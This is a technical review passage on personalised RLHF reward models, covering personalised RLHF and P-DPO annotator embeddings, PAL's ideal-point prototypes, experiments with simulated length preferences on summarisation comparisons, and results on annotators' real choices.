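Li and colleagues propose personalised RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's choices). Their method uses one network for all annotators and adds a small set of numbers for each one. The network learns what annotators have in common, and the added numbers represent how each one differs.

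### An embedding for each annotator

A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the network processes. In personalised RLHF, each annotator also has embeddings, ten in the main experiments. The model looks these up in a table using the annotator's identifier and puts them in front of the text's embeddings. The network then processes the whole sequence as if the text began with extra tokens, although these match no real word.

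Training adjusts the numbers in each annotator's embedding together with the network, using the same comparisons, and nobody decides in advance what the numbers mean. If annotator 7 keeps choosing the shorter summary, training changes annotator 7's embedding to make those choices more probable, and the network learns to score short summaries higher when given a similar embedding.

Li's team tried two ways of building the embedding $e_u$ of annotator $u$. In the individual design, it is a shared part plus a personal offset:

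$$e_u = e_0 + o_u$$

In the cluster design, it is a weighted mix of $K$ vectors that all annotators share:

$$e_u = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\, v_k$$

The name "cluster" fits best when an annotator has a weight of one on a single vector and zero on the others, but other weights are possible, so most annotators can be mixtures. For an unseen annotator, the individual design uses $e_0$ as a generic embedding, and the cluster design uses a separately learned mix.

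The individual design stores more numbers than the cluster design. In the language model that the team used for summaries, each embedding has 4,096 numbers, so ten embeddings per annotator take about 41,000. For 40 annotators, the individual design needs about 1.7 million numbers. The cluster design needs about 205,000 for its five vectors, and each further annotator adds only five weights. Both totals are very small compared with the network's six billion parameters.

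The paper also describes a simpler variant for reward models, in which the annotator has a single vector and the score is its inner product with the network's final representation of the text, $h(x,y)$:

$$r(x,y,u) = e_u \cdot h(x,y)$$

As a gross simplification, suppose $h$ has just two numbers, one for accuracy and one for detail. The longer beach summary has $h = (0.9, 0.8)$, the shorter one has $h = (0.7, 0.3)$, and the shared part $e_0$ is $(1, 1)$.

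| Annotator | Offset | Embedding | Longer summary's score | Shorter summary's score | Chance of choosing the longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes detail | (0, 1) | (1, 2) | 2.5 | 1.3 | 77% |
| Likes brevity | (0, −3) | (1, −2) | −0.7 | 0.1 | 31% |
| Unseen | None | (1, 1) | 1.7 | 1.0 | 67% |

Neither offset changes the weight on accuracy, so what the model learns about accuracy from one annotator also applies to the others. When the embedding goes in front of the text instead, it can change the score in more complicated ways than reweighting two features, but the shared weights still capture what annotators have in common and the embeddings capture how they differ.

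In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a reward model that identifies each annotator in plain text, such as "annotator 7" written in front of the post, alongside personalised RLHF and several other methods. On simulated users with directly opposed tastes, the model with plain-text identifiers did not learn the individual preferences, even with more training data. A likely reason is that the model has to work out that an ordinary number identifies a person, whereas a table of embeddings gives each annotator numbers that training can adjust directly.

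### A loss with a personal and a generic term

The training loss uses every comparison twice, once with the annotator's own embedding and once with the generic one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\alpha \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w,u)-r(x,y_l,u)\big) + (1-\alpha)\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w,u_0)-r(x,y_l,u_0)\big)\Big]$$

Here $u_0$ stands for an unknown annotator, and $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, balances the two terms. If the annotator in the table who likes brevity chooses the shorter beach summary, the loss is 0.37 with the personal embedding, where that summary leads by 0.8, and 1.10 with the generic embedding, where it trails by 0.7. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the total loss is 0.74, and most of the gradient comes from the generic term.

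Annotators who like detail push the generic scores back the other way. The generic term is the pooled loss from earlier sections, so the generic embedding should rank summaries much as a pooled reward model would. If $\alpha$ is 1, the generic term disappears. The individual design still trains $e_0$ in that case, because $e_0$ is part of every annotator's embedding, but the model is never trained to score a summary with $e_0$ alone.

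The same recipe works for DPO, and Li and colleagues call the result P-DPO. The score in the loss becomes an implicit reward that depends on the annotator:

$$\hat r(x,y,u) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x,u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Only the policy $\pi$, not the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, receives the annotator's embedding. The length test used this version, so its "reward model" is the policy itself.

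### Simulated annotators who care only about length

The December 2024 version of the paper tests P-DPO on the 2020 summary comparisons, but with invented preferences. The training data are the 23,299 comparisons mentioned earlier, which the ten most prolific annotators made between summaries from imitation-trained models. The researchers discarded every choice those annotators had made. Seven of the ten became the majority group, for whom the longer summary always wins, and the other three became the minority group, for whom the shorter one always wins. (An earlier version of the paper used the real choices, where the gains were small at best.)

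Only the annotators' identifiers and the pairs each of them saw are real. Annotators in the 2020 data slightly preferred the longer of two similar summaries. If these ten chose the longer one 55% of the time, for example, the invented labels would contradict 45% of the majority group's real choices and 55% of the minority group's, which is nearly half of all the choices in the training data.

Li's team had no access to OpenAI's models, so it started from a public six-billion-parameter model already trained to imitate Reddit users' summaries. It trained a pooled DPO model and several P-DPO models for two passes through the data, with $\beta$ = 0.5. For the test, it relabelled all 16,294 validation comparisons by the same rules. The ten seen annotators had made 4,921 of these, and the other 11,373 came from unseen annotators, whom the team had also divided into a majority and a minority group.

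A model gets a comparison right if it gives a higher implicit reward to the summary that the annotator's rule favours. In the table, "all seen" counts every comparison equally, while the majority and minority columns average over the annotators in each group. P-DPO models have ten embeddings per annotator and an $\alpha$ of 0.5 unless the row lists other values.

| Model | All seen | Seen majority | Seen minority | Unseen |
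|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ten annotators** | | | | |
| Pooled DPO | 58.9% | 74.8% | 25.1% | 55.4% |
| Individual embeddings | 91.0% | 89.3% | 94.4% | 55.3% |
| Five clusters | 91.1% | 89.2% | 94.8% | 54.6% |
| Two clusters | 72.8% | 82.3% | 51.2% | 55.0% |
| Individual, $\alpha$ = 1 | 93.5% | 92.4% | 95.2% | 54.9% |
| Individual, one embedding each | 88.8% | 85.9% | 94.2% | 54.9% |
| Individual, no shared part | 88.9% | 87.1% | 92.0% | 54.8% |
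| **Forty annotators** | | | | |
| Pooled DPO | 54.9% | 68.0% | 30.6% | 57.6% |
| Individual embeddings | 93.0% | 91.9% | 95.1% | 57.9% |
| Five clusters | 91.7% | 90.3% | 94.4% | 56.8% |

The pooled model's accuracies for the majority and the minority add up to almost exactly 100%, as expected from a model that ranks each pair the same way for everyone. It favoured the longer summary in about three quarters of the pairs, which matched the majority's preference but not the minority's.

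With individual embeddings, accuracy on the seen annotators rose by 32 percentage points, and it rose far more for the minority than for the majority. Accuracy did not fall in the larger run, which added 30 annotators who had each made far fewer comparisons than the original ten.

Most of the design choices made little difference. A single embedding per annotator did nearly as well as ten. Leaving out the shared part lowered accuracy by about two points and slowed learning. Removing the generic term from the loss (setting $\alpha$ to 1) raised accuracy on seen annotators by 2.5 points, but accuracy on unseen annotators then fluctuated widely during training, as expected if nothing constrains the generic scores. The published standard errors measure variation across annotators, not across training runs, so differences of two or three points might not reappear in a second run.

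### Why two clusters were not enough

The exception is the two-cluster model, which did no better than chance on the minority. This is surprising because the simulated data contain exactly two kinds of annotator. Li and colleagues suggest that more clusters give the model more flexibility, but two vectors are already flexible enough for this task.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, show that a single vector can represent simulated users' opposite tastes if weights can be negative. They built users who like and dislike different things, and gave each one a reward that is a weighted sum of shared vectors. An existing method requires the weights to be non-negative and add up to one, so with a single vector everyone gets the same ranking, and accuracy was 50.9%. When the researchers allowed negative weights, one user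 could reward what another penalised, and accuracy with a single vector rose to 89.0%. The existing method needed two vectors to reach 88.8%.

The weights in P-DPO have no such restriction. The network processes the embeddings in a more complicated way than a weighted sum, but it only has to tell two kinds of embedding apart, and two vectors are enough to produce them. The model with two clusters therefore probably did poorly because of its training. Its accuracy rose much more slowly than with five clusters, so it might have kept improving with more training. Its average accuracy for the minority was 51.2%, with a standard error of 9.3 points, which for three annotators means a standard deviation of about 16 points. Accuracy therefore varied among the three, but even the highest can't have been far above 70%, while the other P-DPO models reached 92 to 95% for the minority.

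This result suggests that a developer who doesn't know how many tastes real annotators have may not be able to find out by trying different values of $K$. The population here has two types by construction, but $K = 5$ clusters worked and $K = 2$ did not.

### Why the minority did better than the majority

In every successful P-DPO model, accuracy was higher for the minority than for the majority, although the minority had supplied less than a third of the training comparisons. This may be because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens, which lets a policy favour short summaries regardless of their content. If the policy makes every token 10% less likely than the starting model did, the reward falls less for a short summary than for a long one, by about 1.1 points for 21 tokens and 1.5 for 28.

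To favour long summaries, a policy has to make the opposite change and raise the probability of nearly every token in any summary. This is harder because the probabilities at each step must add up to one. A policy that lowers the probability of ordinary tokens must also raise the probability of something else. It could raise the probability of ending the summary immediately, which would fit with the empty summaries that the trained model wrote for the minority.

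### How a simple rule would score

The number of validation comparisons in each group makes it possible to work out how a rule with no training at all would have done. The rule "always choose the longer summary" is right for everyone in the majority and wrong for everyone in the minority, so its accuracy equals the majority's share of the comparisons. Among the ten seen annotators that is 3,371 of 4,921, or 68.5%. A rule that also takes the annotator's group into account would be right every time. (These figures ignore pairs of equal length, for which the instruction to pick the longer or shorter summary has no answer.)

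| | Ten annotators: seen | Ten annotators: unseen | Forty annotators: seen | Forty annotators: unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled DPO | 58.9% | 55.4% | 54.9% | 57.6% |
| P-DPO, individual embeddings | 91.0% | 55.3% | 93.0% | 57.9% |
| Always the longer summary | 68.5% | 63.6% | 63.6% | 71.3% |
| Longer or shorter, by group | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The pooled model does worse than the simplest possible rule in all four columns, although a pooled model could match it. Because 71% of the training labels favour the longer summary, a model minimises the pooled loss by scoring the longer summary about 0.91 higher in every pair, which would give the same results as the rule. The pooled DPO model fell short of that, possibly because each pair has only one label and the model partly memorised contradictory labels. Length may also be hard for it to learn because length is a property of the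 whole summary, while implicit rewards depend heavily on specific tokens, as Razin and colleagues found.

The weak baseline inflates the apparent benefit of personalisation. A better pooled model could have gained about 10 of the 32 points between pooled DPO and individual embeddings by matching the simple rule, without knowing who was choosing. The other 22 or so points are still a large effect, and they require information about the annotator, which a pooled model could get only if the text itself revealed who had judged it.

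The simple rule also helps interpret the results for unseen annotators. A model with no information about a person can at best apply the majority's rule, which would give 63.6% accuracy in the smaller run. All the models reached about 55%, which means they preferred the longer summary in roughly 70% of pairs. In the larger run, accuracy rose to about 58% because the remaining unseen annotators had a larger majority group. The models' preference for longer summaries was no stronger than before.

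### What a planted preference can test

Eldagla and colleagues explicitly use simulated preferences as a positive control, a check that the method can recover a preference known to be in the data. Their 60 simulated users have likes and dislikes among ten concepts, such as formatting and confidence, and all of them judge the same pool of answers. If each user had received separate answers, one pooled score could have succeeded just by recognising whom an answer was written for. In 37% of the pairs, at least two users prefer opposite answers. On new prompts, a single direction for everyone was right 52% of the time, compared with 91% for users' own directions.

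The researchers also planted a preference in the PRISM chatbot ratings. They kept the participants' real pairs of answers but altered the answers' numerical representations so that two groups had opposite preferences along one direction. Accuracy rose from 54% with no planted preference to about 83% with a moderately strong one. On the participants' own choices, the personal part of the model gave no reliable gain. This null result is more informative because the method had detected a strong planted preference with the same amount of data per person, though the method could still have missed a weaker one.

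The length test is also an easy positive control. The model only has to learn whether each identifier belongs to an annotator in the majority or the minority, and a single comparison is enough to reveal this because the simulated annotators are always consistent. The model had more than 2,000 comparisons per annotator. The calculation for the 2020 release suggested that it might take 50 comparisons from a real annotator to estimate even roughly how much they care about length. Dong and colleagues point out that simulated users are perfectly consistent by construction, and doubt that people repeat their own choices more than 90% of the time.

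The high accuracies show that a network can learn a known rule from identifiers and apply it to new summaries, even for two groups who want opposite things. This matters because plain-text identifiers and two clusters both failed at similar tasks. The test doesn't measure how many annotators want shorter summaries, or whether the ten people whose identifiers it used differ at all.

### Conciseness among other tastes

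Li and colleagues ran a second simulated test, with chatbot answers, in which brevity was one of several preferences. GPT-4 had chosen between answers according to six instructions, and the researchers treated each instruction as a user. One user wants answers that are "concise and to the point" and another wants very informative ones. The other four want answers that are, respectively, suitable for a schoolchild, suitable for a specialist, friendly and unfriendly. P-DPO received only the choices and had to infer what each user wanted. GPT-4 was then given the user's instruction and compared P-DPO's answers to 50 new requests with those of other models.

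For the user who wants concise answers, P-DPO beat the pooled DPO model every time. It also beat the untrained starting model 90% of the time, even when that model was explicitly told to be concise. For the user who wants informative answers, the figures were only 63% and 48%. The starting model apparently already favoured fuller answers, so the user who wanted concise ones had more to gain from personal training. These users are far from real ones, since a language model made their choices and each supplied more than 8,000 comparisons. The same language model also judged the results.

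Dong and colleagues compared reward models on the same six users and on eight simulated users whose choices came from existing reward models. Personalised RLHF was the most accurate method on both sets, doing up to 6% better than the second-best method, which trains a separate reward model for each user. Sharing a network therefore seems to help.

One of the eight users had unusual tastes and would agree with the majority's choice only 33% of the time. A pooled reward model did not work for this user, a separate model worked well, and personalised RLHF was only partly successful. The three minority annotators in the length test all followed the same rule, so each could benefit from the other two's comparisons. An annotator who is alone in wanting short summaries has no such comparisons to benefit from, so a separate reward model may be better if that person has made enough comparisons to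 train one.

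## How can a reward model predict the preferences of new annotators?

A new user of a summariser has not yet compared any summaries. P-DPO gives all such users the same generic embedding, so a new user who likes brevity gets the same summaries as other new users. A developer could ask each new user to compare a few pairs of summaries, but a few choices are only enough to estimate a few parameters.

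PAL, the personalised reward model from Chen and colleagues, is designed to estimate few parameters for each person. It uses data from the training annotators to learn a small number of typical preferences and a way to represent summaries. For a new annotator, it estimates only how much weight to give each typical preference.

### Ideal points

PAL builds on the ideal point model, which Clyde Coombs introduced in psychology in 1950. The model places options and people in the same space. A person's ideal point is the location of the option they would like best, whether or not such an option exists. They tend to prefer whichever of two options is closer to this point.

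If summaries differed only in length, the space would be a line. Measure length in units of ten tokens, and let the reward be minus the squared distance from the ideal point $a$. For a summary of length $\ell_1$ and a longer one of length $\ell_2$, the longer one leads by

$$(\ell_1-a)^2-(\ell_2-a)^2=(\ell_2-\ell_1)(2a-\ell_1-\ell_2)$$

In an ideal-point model, people tend to prefer the longer of two summaries when their ideal length is above the midpoint between the two lengths. Each choice is therefore evidence about which side of a midpoint a person's ideal length is on. For example, someone who picks a 40-token summary over a 28-token one probably has an ideal length above 34 tokens.

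The regression in the section on length gave each person a single weight for length, which implies that anyone who prefers longer summaries will always prefer a longer one. A model with an ideal point gives each person a preferred length instead, so a person can like summaries more as they approach that length and less as they exceed it.

Real summaries differ in many other ways, and a language model represents each summary as a list of hundreds of numbers. The straight-line distance between two lists may have little to do with how similar people find the summaries, so a model also has to learn a better measure of distance. *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons* (Xu and Davenport, 2020) showed how to estimate one person's ideal point and the distance measure together. PAL learns one distance measure for everybody.

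### Prototypes and personal weights

PAL comes in two forms. The first, PAL-A, gives annotator $u$ the reward

$$r(x,y,u)=-\lVert f(x,y)-f(a_u)\rVert^2$$

where $f$ is a neural network that maps a post and its summary to a point in a new space. The ideal point $a_u$ passes through the same network. All annotators share $f$, so they agree about which summaries are similar, even if they disagree about which are good.

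The ideal points are also partly shared. PAL learns $K$ prototypes $p_1,\dots,p_K$, which are typical ideal points, and makes each person's ideal point a weighted average of them:

$$a_u=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{u,k}\,p_k,\qquad w_{u,k}\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{u,k}=1$$

Only the model's weights differ from person to person. With two prototypes, each person has one unknown weight, because the second weight is one minus the first.

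This example uses the line again, with prototypes at 2.4 and 4.8 (24 and 48 tokens), and assumes that $f$ outputs the length. The table uses the logistic function to turn differences in reward into probabilities.

| Ideal point | Weight on 2.4 | Weight on 4.8 | Chooses 28 tokens over 40 | Chooses 40 tokens over 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 72% | 90% |
| 4.2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 13% | 58% |
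| 4.8 | 0 | 1 | 3% | 35% |

For the person at 3.0, the squared distances to the 28-token and 40-token summaries are 0.04 and 1.00. The difference is 0.96, so the predicted probability that this person prefers the shorter summary is $\sigma(0.96) \approx 0.72$. For the person at 4.2, the squared distances are 1.96 and 0.04, so the predicted probability of preferring the longer summary is $\sigma(1.92) \approx 0.87$.

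The person at 4.2 prefers a 40-token summary to a 48-token one, so they are not one of the simulated annotators who always choose the longer summary, although their choice in the previous pair is consistent with being one. Someone who always prefers the longer summary needs an ideal point at or beyond the length of the longest summary, and a weighted average of prototypes can only reach that length if at least one prototype does.

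A prototype exactly at the length of the longest summary still doesn't reproduce the simulated rule well. At 4.8, it favors 48 tokens over 47 by only 0.01, which makes the choice nearly even, while the simulated annotators always choose the longer summary. Moving the prototype to 20 increases the difference to 3.05, and the longer summary then wins 95% of the time. This doesn't require anyone to want a 200-token summary. An ideal point that far away mainly represents the direction of the preference, and the strength of the preference becomes almost proportional to the difference in length, as in the regression.

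The unit also matters because it determines how consistently people choose the length closer to their ideal. In units of twenty tokens, every squared distance would be a quarter as large, and the person whose ideal is 30 tokens would choose 28 over 40 only 56% of the time. Nobody has to choose the unit in PAL, because $f$ can stretch or shrink the space during training.

### Preferences that depend on the post

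In PAL-A, each person has one ideal point for all posts. The network $f$ sees the post, so it can still place a 40-token summary of a simple post differently from a 40-token summary of a complicated one. The second form, PAL-B, makes the preference itself depend on the post:

$$r(x,y,u)=\langle f(y),z_u(x)\rangle,\qquad z_u(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{u,k}\,g_k(x)$$

Here each prototype $g_k$ maps a post to a direction in the space of summaries. The personal weights mix these directions into $z_u(x)$. The reward is the inner product of $z_u(x)$ and the summary's direction $f(y)$, so it is high when the two point the same way. Since $f(y)$ and each $g_k(x)$ have length one, every reward lies between −1 and 1.

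If one prototype points towards detail and the other points in exactly the opposite direction, someone with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 has half of the first prototype's preference for detail, and someone with equal weights is indifferent to it. A consistent preference for longer summaries is easier to express as a direction than as a point, because a longer summary could overshoot a point. With the plain logistic function, the largest possible difference between two summaries' scores, which is 2, would give a probability of only 88% that the higher-scoring one is preferred. This doesn't affect how the summaries are ranked, and PAL also permits steeper functions.

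(The signs in the *PAL* paper vary. It calls the squared distance in PAL-A a "reward" even though smaller is better, and a footnote in Chen and colleagues' first version says that "cost" would be a better word. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) restates the model so that a higher reward means a summary closer to the ideal point, which is also the convention here.)

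### Training, and fitting a newcomer

PAL uses the usual loss, but with scores that depend on the annotator. Training starts from random prototypes and weights. At each step, the algorithm takes a batch of comparisons from different annotators, mixes the prototypes according to each annotator's weights, and scores both summaries in each comparison. It then adjusts the shared networks, the prototypes and the weights together to reduce the loss. The softmax function keeps the weights positive and makes them add up to one. In the summary experiments, the model produces a score after every token, and later scores count more toward the loss.

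Chen's team gave the personal weights a learning rate 50 times that of the small networks on top and about 500 times that of the language model underneath. They wanted training to try different mixtures for each annotator before the prototypes settled.

For a new annotator, the algorithm freezes everything except the person's weights, which start at random values and are adjusted to fit the person's own comparisons. In the example with prototypes at 2.4 and 4.8, suppose a new annotator judges ten pairs of summaries, each pairing 28 tokens with 40, and picks the shorter summary seven times. The best fit gives the shorter summary a 70% chance of being chosen. This requires its reward to be 0.85 higher, which puts the person's ideal point at 3.05, or about 30 tokens, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The standard error is about 3 tokens, so if the model is right, ten comparisons are enough to distinguish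 this person from someone whose ideal is 42 tokens.

If the new annotator picks the shorter summary all ten times, the fit moves their ideal point to 2.4, which is as far towards brevity as the prototypes allow, even if they would like 15 tokens best.

If a new annotator has made no comparisons, the model uses the average of the seen annotators' weights. This can produce preferences that none of them has. For example, if seven annotators have an ideal length of 48 tokens and three have an ideal length of 24, the average is 40.8. The model then predicts that the new annotator prefers 40 tokens to 48, although seven of the ten seen annotators prefer 48.

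*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for personalised reward models, replaces PAL's stored weights with a small network that predicts them, so that the model can handle people who supply no comparisons. The network can predict different weights for two people only if its input includes information about them.

### Why a few comparisons might be enough

*Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (2024) notes that locating an arbitrary ideal point in a $D$-dimensional space takes at least on the order of $D$ comparisons, even when the distance measure is known. Learning the distance measure from the same person takes at least $D(D+1)/2$ more measurements. PAL's preference space in the summary experiments has 512 dimensions, which brings the total to 131,840 measurements from one person.

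*One for All* (2022) proves that when enough people share a distance measure, each one needs to supply only about $D$ comparisons instead of about $D^2$, because the measure is learned from everyone's comparisons together. But 512 comparisons is still far more than most people would put up with. Prototypes reduce the number further by restricting where an ideal point can be. Once the prototypes have been learned, the model has to estimate only $K$ weights.

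Chen and colleagues prove two theorems that make this precise. Both limit the excess loss, which is how much worse the trained model does on average than the best possible model of the same kind. The first is about new pairs judged by seen annotators. If $N$ annotators each make $m$ comparisons, the excess loss is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2+KD+KN}{Nm}}$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. When the number of annotators is at least of order $D^2$, this simplifies to $\sqrt{K/m}$. The number of dimensions drops out, and each person needs about $K$ comparisons. Twice as many prototypes would require twice as many comparisons from each person to keep the same bound.

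The second theorem is about unseen annotators, who supply $m$ comparisons of their own after training. Their excess loss is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2+DK^2}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{K}{m}}$$

The first term is the error from learning the space and the prototypes from a limited number of people. In this bound, it shrinks only when more people take part, no matter how many comparisons each of them makes. The second term is the error from estimating the new annotator's weights, which again requires about $K$ comparisons.

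The proofs cover only PAL-A with a linear $f$ and with fewer prototypes than dimensions and fewer than annotators. They also assume that the two options in each comparison are independent random points spread evenly over a sphere. Pairs of summaries don't fit this assumption, since both describe the same post and often come from the same model.

The small number of annotators is an even bigger problem. The main summary experiment trained on ten people, and if $D$ is 512, the first term of the second bound is about 160. The loss in the theorem can never exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing here. The theorems explain why a few comparisons could be enough after training on a very large population, but only experiments can show whether a few are enough after training on ten people.

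### Results with simulated length preferences

Chen's team tested PAL on the data from the smaller P-DPO experiment, with the same ten annotators and simulated length preferences. The only change was to set aside a tenth of the training comparisons for validation.

The dataset of new annotators consists of the 31 people outside the original ten who had made at least 100 usable comparisons. A randomly chosen 70% of them were assigned to prefer longer summaries and the rest to prefer shorter ones, and their real choices were replaced to match.

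The models in the table all have two prototypes and build on OPT-350M, a public language model with about 350 million parameters. The small versions train only small networks on top of the frozen language model, while the large versions also train the language model itself.

| Version | Seen annotators | Newcomers, 10 comparisons each | Newcomers, 20 each | Newcomers, 100 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
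| PAL-B, large | 92.8% | 91.6% | 91.7% | 92.0% |
| PAL-B, small | 79.5% | 74.7% | 77.4% | 77.8% |
| PAL-A, large | 90.0% | 73.4% | 74.0% | 74.4% |
| PAL-A, small | 52.9% | 50.1% | 50.6% | 50.4% |

The large version of PAL-B does almost as well for new annotators as for annotators seen in training. With a single prototype, which makes it a pooled reward model, it reached only 60.0% on seen annotators. Always choosing the longer summary would score 68.5% on the same comparisons, so part of the gain from a second prototype again comes from a weak baseline. With two prototypes, the model scores about 24 percentage points higher than this simple rule.

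About 70% of the newcomers always want the longer summary, so always choosing it would be right roughly 70% of the time if each newcomer made a similar number of comparisons. In the other results, the small PAL-B and the large PAL-A are only a few points more accurate than that.

The large PAL-A's drop from 90% to 73% is surprising because the newcomers follow the same two rules as the seen annotators. Weights copied from any seen annotator in the same group should have worked about as well for a newcomer. More comparisons didn't help, and the newcomers' pairs can't have been much harder, since PAL-B did well on them. Most likely, good weights existed but the fitting procedure failed to find them. Chen and colleagues recommend PAL-B as the default and say that PAL-A may take more engineering to get right.

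Two prototypes were enough for PAL-B, whereas P-DPO with two clusters did no better than chance for the minority. This supports the earlier suggestion that P-DPO's problem with two clusters came from its training. PAL's much higher learning rate for the personal weights may have helped it avoid this problem, but nobody has tested this directly.

The choice of language model also makes a large difference to the small versions, which can use only the information the frozen model provides. The small PAL-A's accuracy on seen annotators rose from 52.9% to 73.0% when the researchers replaced OPT-350M with DistilBERT. They suggest that DistilBERT represents whole sentences better. The same change added less than 2 percentage points for the large PAL-A, which can adapt its language model. The best result on seen annotators, about 97%, came from a large PAL-B built on a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

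### The comparison with P-DPO

The *PAL* paper reports that its model is 1.7 percentage points more accurate than P-DPO for seen annotators and 36 points more accurate for unseen ones. The difference for seen annotators (92.8% versus 91.1%) is within two standard deviations of PAL's results across five training runs. PAL's model has about 350 million parameters, compared with six billion for P-DPO's. But PAL only scores summaries, so a developer who uses it still needs another model to write them, whereas P-DPO's model does both.

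The second figure, 91.6 minus 55.3, compares two different tasks. PAL received ten comparisons from each newcomer before the test, while Li and colleagues gave P-DPO none. The newcomers were also different. P-DPO's score is based on 11,373 validation comparisons by everyone outside the original ten annotators, and PAL's on the 31 people with at least 100 comparisons each.

A model with no information about the new annotators can score at most 63.6% on Li's test, so at least 28 of the 36 points are unattainable for any such model. PAL would have a similar limit without any comparisons from the new annotators.

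A fairer test would give both models the same ten comparisons. P-DPO's cluster design would suit this well, since one could freeze the network and the five shared vectors and fit only the newcomer's five weights, but Li's team did not try it. Chen and colleagues report that PAL beats P-DPO and pooled DPO with as few as two comparisons per newcomer, but they take the scores for those two models from Li's team, which used no comparisons from newcomers.

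### What ten comparisons can reveal

The simulated newcomers are also unusually easy to identify, since a single choice reveals which rule a person follows. PAL needs slightly more than one choice because it sometimes misjudges which summary is longer. Suppose it correctly identifies the longer summary in 93% of pairs and assigns each newcomer to the group that best matches their choices. After one comparison, it would assign 93% of newcomers to the right group and predict about 87% of their later choices. After three, it would predict about 92%, matching the real model's accuracy after 100. The flat results between 10 and 100 comparisons are therefore expected when people follow a rule with perfect consistency.

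Less consistent people would take more comparisons to identify. If those who like detail chose the longer summary 60% of the time and those who like brevity chose it 40% of the time, ten comparisons would put a person in the right group only 73% of the time, even with a perfect measure of length. Fifty would do so 92% of the time. Cai and colleagues allow 50 comparisons per new annotator in their tests on real choices.

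### How many prototypes?

A developer with real data wouldn't know the right number of prototypes and would have to choose it by testing each option on comparisons held back from training.

To test the effect of using the wrong number of prototypes, Chen's team simulated 100 people, each with one of three ideal points in a two-dimensional space. PAL predicted 72.2% of choices correctly with one prototype, 84.0% with two, and 91.3% with three. The single prototype ended up near the centre of the three true ideal points and represented nobody well. With two prototypes, one settled near a true ideal point and the other about halfway between the remaining two, so the people in those two groups shared a prototype that was a compromise between them.

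Extra prototypes also have drawbacks. In another test, artificial people with interests such as art, maths or music said whether they agreed with various statements. The more prototypes the model had, the more answers it needed from each newcomer, as the theorem predicts. In the first version of the paper, Chen and colleagues also warn that several prototypes can do worse than one when each seen annotator has made too few comparisons.

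### People outside the range of the prototypes

PAL can represent a new annotator only as a mixture of its existing prototypes. Since the weights can't be negative and must add up to one, every ideal point lies between the prototypes (in their convex hull). With prototypes at 24 and 48 tokens, PAL can represent someone who wants 30 but not someone who wants 60. It would place that person at 48 and predict that they prefer 48 tokens to 60, even if they had repeatedly chosen 60.

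Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest adding prototypes as new kinds of people arrive, but leave this for future work. Their second theorem doesn't help, because it compares the trained model only with the best model of the same kind, and even the best mixture of $K$ prototypes may predict an unusual person's preferences poorly. A developer could notice the problem if the best weights failed to predict the newcomer's own comparisons. But a careless annotator's comparisons would also be hard to predict, and learning a new prototype would take far more data than fitting a few weights.

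The length experiment can't measure how often this happens, because every newcomer in it follows one of the two rules in PAL's training data. Among real annotators, those whose tastes are missing from the training group are the most likely to fall outside the range. If selection had removed the annotators who like brevity, no prototype would lie near their ideal points. Ten comparisons from a newcomer who likes brevity could then move the model only as far as the remaining annotator who likes detail least.

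## Do the gains hold on annotators' real choices?

In the tests with simulated length preferences, telling the model who was choosing raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points. The first version of the personalised RLHF paper, which Li and colleagues posted in February 2024, used the same ten annotators' real choices. On these, the best personalised reward model was right 61.7% of the time, 1.4 points more than the pooled model's 60.3%.

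The two tests were otherwise similar. Both started from the same six-billion-parameter model and used almost the same 23,000 training comparisons and the same validation data. In the 2024 test, each annotator had one embedding instead of ten, and training made one pass through the data instead of two. A single embedding did nearly as well as ten on the simulated labels, so the number of embeddings is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

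Li's team trained both separate reward models and DPO policies. As before, $\alpha$ is the weight on the personal term of the loss.

| Model | Reward model, seen | Reward model, unseen | DPO, seen | DPO, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 60.3% | 59.2% | 60.5% | 61.0% |
| Individual embeddings, $\alpha$ = 0.5 | 61.7% | 60.7% | 61.3% | 62.0% |
| Individual embeddings, $\alpha$ = 1 | 58.6% | 57.1% | 60.1% | 60.5% |
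| Five clusters, $\alpha$ = 0.5 | 59.7% | 59.9% | 61.0% | 61.3% |
| Five clusters, $\alpha$ = 1 | 58.8% | 59.9% | 59.2% | 59.6% |

Three of the four personalised reward models did worse than the pooled one on the annotators they were trained on. Dropping the generic term ($\alpha$ = 1) had slightly improved results for seen annotators with simulated labels, but on real choices it lowered accuracy in seven of the eight comparisons and made almost no difference in the other.

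Li and colleagues conclude that their best model accommodates the personal preferences of seen annotators, but the results for unseen annotators make this hard to accept. For unseen annotators, the model uses the generic embedding and has no information about the person, yet it leads the pooled model by 1.45 points, the same as for seen annotators. With DPO, the lead is 0.9 points for seen annotators and 1.0 for unseen ones. The improvement probably didn't come from information about individual preferences. The embeddings may have slightly improved the shared part of the model, or the gain may be due to chance.

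The accuracies for individual annotators are just as inconclusive. The 1.45-point lead amounts to 71 of the 4,921 comparisons, and 39 of them come from the annotator who made the most comparisons, for whom accuracy rose by 3.3 points. With DPO, accuracy for that annotator fell slightly. The strongest sign of a real personal taste comes from the sixth annotator, for whom accuracy rose by about 4 points with both methods, but that is only 14 or 15 of 360 comparisons.

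### Five annotators with equal amounts of data

Park and colleagues also used real choices. Their five annotators each supplied 5,373 comparisons for training and 1,238 for testing. Their reward model gives each annotator personal weights on a shared representation of the summary. In one version, they froze the whole language model and trained only the personal weights. In another, they froze the first 70% of its layers and let training adapt the rest. They also sorted the annotators into two clusters and trained one reward model per cluster, which gives each model more data but treats everyone in a cluster alike.

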